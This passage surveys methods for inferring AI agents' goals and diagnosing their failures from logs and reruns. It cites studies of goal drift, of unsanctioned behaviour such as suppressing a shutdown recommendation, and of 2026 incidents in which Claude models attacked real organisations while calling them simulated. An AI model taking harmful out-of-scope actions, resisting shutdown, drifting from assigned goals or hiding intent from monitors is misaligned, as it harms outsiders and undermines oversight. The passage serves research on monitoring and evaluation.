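Most work on redesign assumes that agents follow efficient or nearly efficient plans. An agent that sometimes takes a wrong turn can enter the path for another goal, so the observer may still be confused even when the design separates the efficient plans. *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents* (Kasumba, Yu and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to predict the worst-case distinctiveness of an environment for a given type of agent, including inefficient ones. A second program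 uses those predictions to search for improvements within set limits. In experiments with people, the redesigned environments made the participants' goals easier to recognise. The method avoids much of the computation that earlier methods required, but the observer needs a realistic model of how the agent behaves, including its mistakes.

### Agents that make their goals clear

An agent can also help by choosing actions that reveal its goal, which researchers call legible behaviour. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) studies agents that do this for an observer who can see only part of the environment. The agent tracks what the observer has seen, works out what the observer probably believes, and plans actions to bring that belief closer to the truth.

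In one test, an agent had to reach one of three goals in a maze where the observer could see only one row of squares. An agent heading for the left-hand goal went to the leftmost visible square and stepped in and out of view several times before moving on. It scored −3.59 on a measure that combined the observer's uncertainty with a penalty for moving, compared with −4.12 for an agent that took the shortest route.

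The clearer behaviour required extra movement, which raised the movement penalty from 0.13 to 0.15 for the left-hand goal and from 0.11 to 0.18 for the middle one. Planning is also much harder, because the agent must consider the observer's possible beliefs as well as its own position. Lepers and colleagues prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete for tasks of limited length, so no known method solves every case quickly.

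The approach also requires that the agent be built to cooperate and have accurate information about what the observer can see. An agent trying to hide its goal could use the same information to stay out of view or to appear where it would mislead the observer.

Legible behaviour can look irrational. The shortest route to the middle goal was only about 61% as long as the one the agent took. The rationality measure would penalise that detour much as it penalised the delivery robot's trip to the basement. An observer who sees an agent repeatedly step into view should therefore find out whether it was designed to signal its goal before treating the extra steps as waste.

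## Judging language model agents from their logs

An observer who wants to know why a language model agent did something usually starts with its log. The log is mostly text and, unlike a robot's trace, may include the agent's own account of its reasons. But text is harder to score than moves on a grid.

### What a log holds and what it lacks

A full log records the input and output of each step in a session, in order. The input is the text the agent received, such as instructions, earlier messages and files. The output may include a message, stated reasoning and a tool call, which is a request to run a command or use another program. For each tool call, the log should contain the arguments, the result and whether the call succeeded. The logs in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also include the configuration and code of the system around the model.

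Many logs record only an agent's outputs, not its inputs. Chen and colleagues examined 184 failures from Who&When, an earlier benchmark with such logs. In at least 21% of these failures, developers could not reliably find the fault without the missing inputs.

Even a full log shows what a command returned but not everything the command changed. A deletion can succeed and still break a job on another machine hours after the log ends. The agent's stated reasoning may also be missing, or the model's developer may release only a summary of it. Even when the reasoning is available, it may not be what led to the action.

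### Why the planning methods transfer poorly

The cost-difference method and the rationality measure both depend on the best plan for each candidate goal, which nobody can calculate for an agent working on a developer's computer. Nobody can list every candidate goal in advance either, since an agent trying to get tests to pass may adopt sensible but unexpected subgoals, such as going back to an older version of a library. Without a known best plan, the observer can't tell whether 40 steps spent on one bug were wasteful.

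Researchers have replaced the missing plan with weaker standards. *TrajAD* calls a run inefficient if a shorter run would have reached the same outcome, which is close to the idea behind the rationality measure. *TrajAD* could apply this definition because it created its inefficient runs by adding loops and detours to successful ones. An observer with a new log has no shorter run to compare it with.

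*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's run against rules that any correct run should satisfy. A language model writes the rules from the tools' descriptions, any written policy and the run so far. In one case, an agent told a customer that 11 T-shirt options were available, and a rule checked this by counting the options again in the tool's result. Such a rule can show that a step was wrong even if nobody knows what the best step would have been.

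### Finding the faulty step

A conventional program usually stops with an error message where it fails, but *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can fail silently and continue until it produces a wrong result. Failure attribution means finding the step that caused the failure.

Researchers differ on which step in a log to blame for a failure. Suppose a coding agent misreads a note at step 3, moves old_data to the recycle bin at step 8 and empties the bin at step 12. *FALAT* (2026) looks for an error whose correction would have prevented the failure, which fits all three steps. Chen and colleagues look for the point where failure became inevitable, which is step 12. *TrajAD* looks for the first step that went wrong, which is step 3. If another agent was supposed to check the deletion and missed the problem, Chen and colleagues would blame the checker.

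People disagree even when they share a definition. Chen and colleagues' annotators reached an agreement of 0.64 on which step was faulty, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Labelling is also slow. Barke and colleagues' annotators needed 62.5 hours to label 170 failed runs.

The usual alternative is to give the log to a language model and ask it to find the step where the agent went wrong. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that such judges can be unreliable on long runs. Barke and colleagues tested whether GPT-5 does better with a list of broken rules, a checklist of failure types, or both. The table shows how often GPT-5 named the exact step.

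| Type of run | Median steps | GPT-5 alone | With the best added evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Cloud service incidents | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Web and file tasks | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Mixed tasks | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

The paper reports an average improvement of 75% over earlier work, but the gains over GPT-5 alone are much smaller. The last column also shows the best of several configurations for each type of run, and the best one for cloud incidents used only the checklist. Broken rules can also mislead the judge. In one run, an agent wrongly assumed it had downloaded a PDF and planned around it, but the checks drew attention to a blocked request at step 51, which was a later symptom of that mistake.

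Chen and colleagues measured how much the missing inputs matter, using 220 failed runs from three agent systems. With full logs, their best method for reading a log found the exact step where the run went wrong 30% of the time, and rerunning the system from suspected steps raised this to 33%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, the log-reading method found the step 17% of the time. The judge found the step 28% of the time when shown the whole log at once, and 17% when it went through the log one step at a time.

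The much higher accuracy in newer results depends on where the errors came from. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, trained a simple model on labelled failures to compare the wording of the steps within a run. It found the exact faulty step in 91% of 6,257 runs with planted errors, but in only 27% of 218 natural failures from Chen and colleagues' collection. The runs with planted errors are shorter, with about 6 candidate steps each compared with 27 in the natural failures, which explains part of the gap. Planted errors may also differ in wording from the text around them. The 27% figure is the better guide to accuracy on real logs.

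Requiring an answer to name the exact step is strict when the reader will look at the surrounding steps anyway. *TrajAudit* (2026), a study of coding agents, therefore also measures how often answers fall within a set distance of the right step, and separately checks whether the explanation is correct.

These accuracy figures don't measure how often a method would flag a sound run, because every run in these tests had failed. Work on detectors trained on both sound and failed runs comes closer to measuring this. TrajAD's dataset has 63,484 runs, half of them normal, and its anomalies include agents that continue after the task is finished or has become impossible. General-purpose models struggled to identify the anomalous runs and did even worse at locating the error. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) reports F1 scores of 0.88 to 0.94 for a small, fast detector on balanced data, but most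 of the detector's alarms could still be false where bad runs are rare.

### Logs that show a failure but not its source

*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tests which parts of a log an observer needs. In its simulated workflows, an agent has to update a particular record. In 216 faulty runs, one component picks a reference to the wrong record, and the mistake takes effect several steps later. The other 96 runs are clean.

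Given the full log, five frontier models detected the failures almost perfectly and found the step where the fault began in 34% to 97% of cases. Zhu and Pu then removed most of the content but kept the order of events, the tools used and whether each step succeeded. Detection stayed almost perfect, but the models found that step at most 0.5% of the time. They nearly always picked the later step that changed the wrong record. Claude Code's default telemetry, which omits commands and tool contents, is closer to this stripped version than to the full log.

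The most important field was the decision's content, which showed which reference the component had picked. No model found the source of the fault without it. Zhu and Pu had built the faulty runs in pairs that became identical when this field was removed, so no method could then have scored above 50%.

An observer should decline to name a source when the log fits more than one. To test whether models do this, Zhu and Pu used pairs of runs with different faults but identical visible logs. They told the models to say the evidence was insufficient in such cases, and also tried a prompt that asked the models to rule out the alternatives before answering. The table gives percentages for logs that still contained plenty of detail.

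| Model | Unsupported answers: plain instruction | Unsupported answers: ruling out alternatives | Needless refusals: plain instruction | Needless refusals: ruling out alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4 | 13.9 | 24.3 | 34.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5 | 38.9 | 3.5 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

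When the ambiguous logs contained little detail, no model gave an unsupported answer. Detail irrelevant to identifying the source seems to have made the models more likely to name a source.

The workflows are artificial, and their final step shows whether the right record changed, which makes detection easy. The same five models found the faulty step only 10% to 24% of the time when given full logs of natural failures from Chen and colleagues' collection, although Zhu and Pu had shortened long inputs.

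### Drift from an assigned goal

Some failures have no single faulty step, because the agent moves away from its goal gradually. *Technical Report* (2025), an evaluation of goal drift in language model agents, studied this with simulated investment decisions. The agents spent a phase of the task on an instrumental goal, which is a step towards their assigned goal. The researchers scored both drift through actions, which means making investments that don't serve the assigned goal, and drift through inaction, which means keeping investments that suited only the instrumental goal.

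Drift through inaction is easy to miss in a log, because an action the agent never took, such as a sale, leaves no entry. To notice it, an observer has to list what the agent should have done by a given point and check the log for anything missing.

All the agents drifted when the researchers pressured them to, and they drifted more after longer instrumental phases. A prompt that told them to pursue only the assigned goal reduced drift considerably. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that newer models resist such pressure well in a stock-trading simulation. But when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often adopted its drift. The newer agent's log alone would then show the wrong behaviour but not where it came from.

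These scores are for agents whose goal the researchers had assigned, so they don't show how often a detector would wrongly report drift. Also, if a user changes the goal partway through and the log omits the user's message, an obedient agent will look as if it had drifted.

### Errors that vary between runs

If an observer can run the same task several times, they can ask whether the agent fails in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split an agent's error into two parts:

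error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the agent's average result and the correct one. Variance measures how much the results differ from one another. Incoherence is the share of the error due to variance:

incoherence = variance / error.

Suppose a coding agent should delete exactly 10 obsolete files, and the observer runs it four times.

| Agent | Files deleted in each run | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
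|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14, 14, 14, 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| B | 6, 14, 6, 14 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| C | 10, 14, 14, 18 | 16 | 8 | 24 | 0.33 |

A and B have the same error but need different explanations. A may have a false belief about which files are obsolete, or a different goal. No fixed belief of that sort explains B's results. Incoherence is a share of the error, so it doesn't measure how large the error is. An agent that deletes 10 files in three runs and 11 in the fourth has an error of only 0.25 but an incoherence of 0.75.

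Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 on multiple-choice questions, coding tasks and safety questions. In every setting, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Incoherence also rose sharply when a model reasoned for longer than usual on the same problem, so differences in problem difficulty alone don't explain the pattern.

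Larger models' errors were more coherent on easy tasks, but equally or less coherent on hard ones. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. As these models grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, so their ability to aim for the right target improved more than their ability to reach it reliably.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measurements don't fully support this, because an agent with a fixed goal can still produce varied results. For example, an agent trying to free disk space may delete different files in each run, depending on which it finds first. It looks incoherent when scored against a list of the files it should have deleted, even though its goal never changes. Unlike preference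 tests, the method also needs a known correct answer, and Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what it can show about open-ended or hidden goals. The models they tested date from 2025.

Averaging several attempts reduces variance, but an agent can't average its way out of an irreversible deletion.

### Inferring what makes a model misbehave

An observer learns more from repeated runs by changing something between them. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) did this in *Propensity Inference* to study "unsanctioned" behaviour, meaning actions a model takes on its own that go against people's norms or intentions. In one of their 11 scenarios, a model sorts messages for a chief executive and can suppress one that recommends shutting the model down.

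They varied 12 features of each scenario independently. Six were strategic, such as whether the model was under threat, whether its goals conflicted with people's, and whether misbehaving would achieve anything. The other six included instructions about how independently to act, the amount of irrelevant text and the date. They collected about 629,000 runs from 23 models and fitted the formula

P(unsanctioned action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b* − *c*₁ − … − *c*₁₂)).

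Here *b* sets the starting rate for a given model and scenario, and each *c* is the effect of one feature. A feature that doubles the odds raises a 10% rate to about 18% and a 50% rate to about 67%.

Strategic and non-strategic features explained about equal shares of the behaviour. Giving a model a goal, or putting its goal in conflict with people's, increased unsanctioned behaviour in 92% of the cases where the effect was clear. Whether the action would work made little difference. An agent that acts to bring about an outcome should be sensitive to whether its action will work, so this is some evidence that the models were not strongly driven by consequences. But Järviniemi and colleagues made this feature less prominent than the threats and conflicts, and they don't know whether the models noticed it.

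Such experiments are prone to an error that Järviniemi and colleagues call circular analysis. Suppose a researcher writes 20 versions of a scenario in which a model is under threat, and the model misbehaves 5% of the time in each. The researcher runs each version 20 times and keeps the one with the most misbehaviour, which will usually show at least three cases, or 15%. If the researcher then removes the threat and runs that version again, the rate will probably drop towards 5% because the first result was high by chance, but it will look as if the threat had caused the misbehaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this problem by tuning their scenarios on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models.

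Rates of unsanctioned behaviour still need checking against the logs. In one scenario, a user asks the model to send an email about an urgent purchase, and not sending it counts as unsanctioned. Recent Claude models almost always sent the email when there was no conflict of goals and often didn't when there was. The logs show that the models had often asked the user for clarification first, so what looks like sabotage may have been caution.

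Järviniemi and colleagues say that their study lacks an explicit account of what the models believed about their situation and what outcomes they were working towards. Without one, we can't tell from a change in rates why a model acted as it did.

### Explaining the 2026 incidents

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic tried to work out what its models had believed in four real cases. Each model was doing a security exercise that involved finding hidden text on a fictional company's machine. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had given the models access, and they ended up attacking real organisations. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

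Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) first described three of these cases in July. At the time, the company thought they were closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation and wrote that it shouldn't have made such strong claims based only on what the models said they believed.

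The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic showed each tool result from the run, without its context, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly reached that conclusion only three times, in about 1% of its actions.

This gap alone doesn't prove biased reasoning. The fresh copies hadn't read the instructions, while the original had been told it had no internet access, so it had good reason to doubt that it was on the real internet. But such doubt should weaken as evidence builds up, and Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions in which it could have gathered it. A model that is 99% sure it is in a simulation, and then sees seven independent signs that are each twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, should think the real internet slightly more likely.

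Anthropic paused the log at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The model said yes up to 88% of the time soon after it had committed to its plan. By action 250 it said yes only about 15% of the time, although it had seen more evidence by then that its actions might do so.

The strongest evidence came from editing the logs and letting the models continue from the edited versions, like the counterfactual tests in the previous section, which rerun an agent in altered conditions.

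| Model | What Anthropic changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Added signs that the internet was real | It said the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from 11%, but went ahead about 45% of the time either way |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Added a flat statement that the system was real | It always dropped its original plan, though it looked for a simulated route in 22% of reruns |
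| Internal research model | Wrote into its reasoning that the company was real | It backed off in 100% of reruns, up from 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added signs that the company was real | It acted against the target in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% before |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | It acted against the target in 23% of reruns, mostly by reading |

These results suggest different explanations for similar behaviour. Opus 4.7 already knew that the company was real but assumed that the exercise covered it, so only evidence about permission changed its behaviour. The internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was not. It stopped when it recognised a real company's name. Mythos 5's behaviour barely depended on whether it thought its target might be real, so a false belief does little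 to excuse it.

Anthropic called the behaviour reckless, meaning a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real, and parts of its plan, such as looking for money, were unlikely to belong to any exercise. At one point it estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When asked why it was going ahead, it lowered the estimate to 1–2% or less. If solving the exercise earns 1 point and harming a real organisation loses 100, going ahead has an expected loss even at 2%.

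The calculation also shows that a score based on the task alone would miss harm to outsiders. Anthropic found no sign of any goal beyond the assigned exercise, and some of the harmful actions may have been efficient steps towards it. Those actions look irrational only if the observer counts that harm against the agent.

Momentum also seems to have contributed. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope just before Mythos 5's next action, the model stopped 90% of the time, but it stopped only 40% of the time when three of its own turns came between the reminder and that action.

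Tools that read Mythos 5's internal activations found signs that the environment was real in 19% of the actions where the model called it simulated. But these tools can produce false explanations, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. Anthropic found no single cause in training and couldn't say whether the internal research model would have stopped eventually. That model backed off within ten actions in 5.5% of reruns. If each stretch of ten actions were an independent chance to stop, it would probably have stopped within about 130 actions, but it might have gone on indefinitely if its decisions were closely linked.

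Anthropic was also judging its own models, mostly using other language models as graders. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

### Stated reasoning as evidence

Stated reasoning can hide a problem from an observer or reveal one. Anthropic used a language model to monitor the incident logs. It flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, in which the model insisted that everything was simulated, and about 50% when the reasoning was removed. But the monitor would probably have missed the internal research model's incident if that model hadn't written about the harm it had caused. An observer can therefore check a log both with and without the stated reasoning, and look closely wherever the verdicts differ.

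Asking the agent afterwards is also unreliable, because its answers can depend on how the question is put. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when it was told that its reply would stay private. In 75% of its answers, Opus 4.7 said that it had permission to access the real system, but when asked pointedly who had given that permission, it always conceded that it had none. The model may have been correcting itself honestly, or it may have been agreeing with what the question implied. Anthropic still relies on stated reasoning and follow-up answers more than on its other methods, mainly because researchers have the most experience in interpreting them.

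A stated belief is good evidence of why an agent acted if changing the belief changes what the agent does. By this test, Opus 4.7's belief that it had permission helps to explain its actions, while Mythos 5's talk of a simulation explains much less. The developer with the missing folder can easily run this test. If the agent wrote that old_data was obsolete, the developer can give the agent a copy of the project with a note saying the folder is in use. If the agent still deletes the folder, it didn't delete the original because it believed the folder was obsolete.

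### When the agent suspects a test

A model that thinks it is in a test may behave better than usual because it expects to be watched, or worse because it thinks nothing is at stake. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Claude Opus 5 in 31%. In all of these runs, the model had described at least part of the situation as fake.

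It was right that the situation was a simulation. The rates therefore don't measure how often the same models would cause harm when the stakes are real, and Anthropic warns against relying on them. The rates are evidence of how the models may act once they conclude that nothing is real, and the original incident shows that models can reach that conclusion by mistake.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also distort comparisons between conditions. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the Claude 4.5 models became more likely to say they were being tested because of conflicts between their goals and people's goals. Such conflicts also increased unsanctioned behaviour, so suspicion could explain part of that increase. The researchers could check this only for models whose full reasoning they could read, and a model may suspect a test without saying so.

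If an agent on a live system writes that it must be in a simulation, the observer can treat this like any other false belief and check whether it explains the agent's behaviour.
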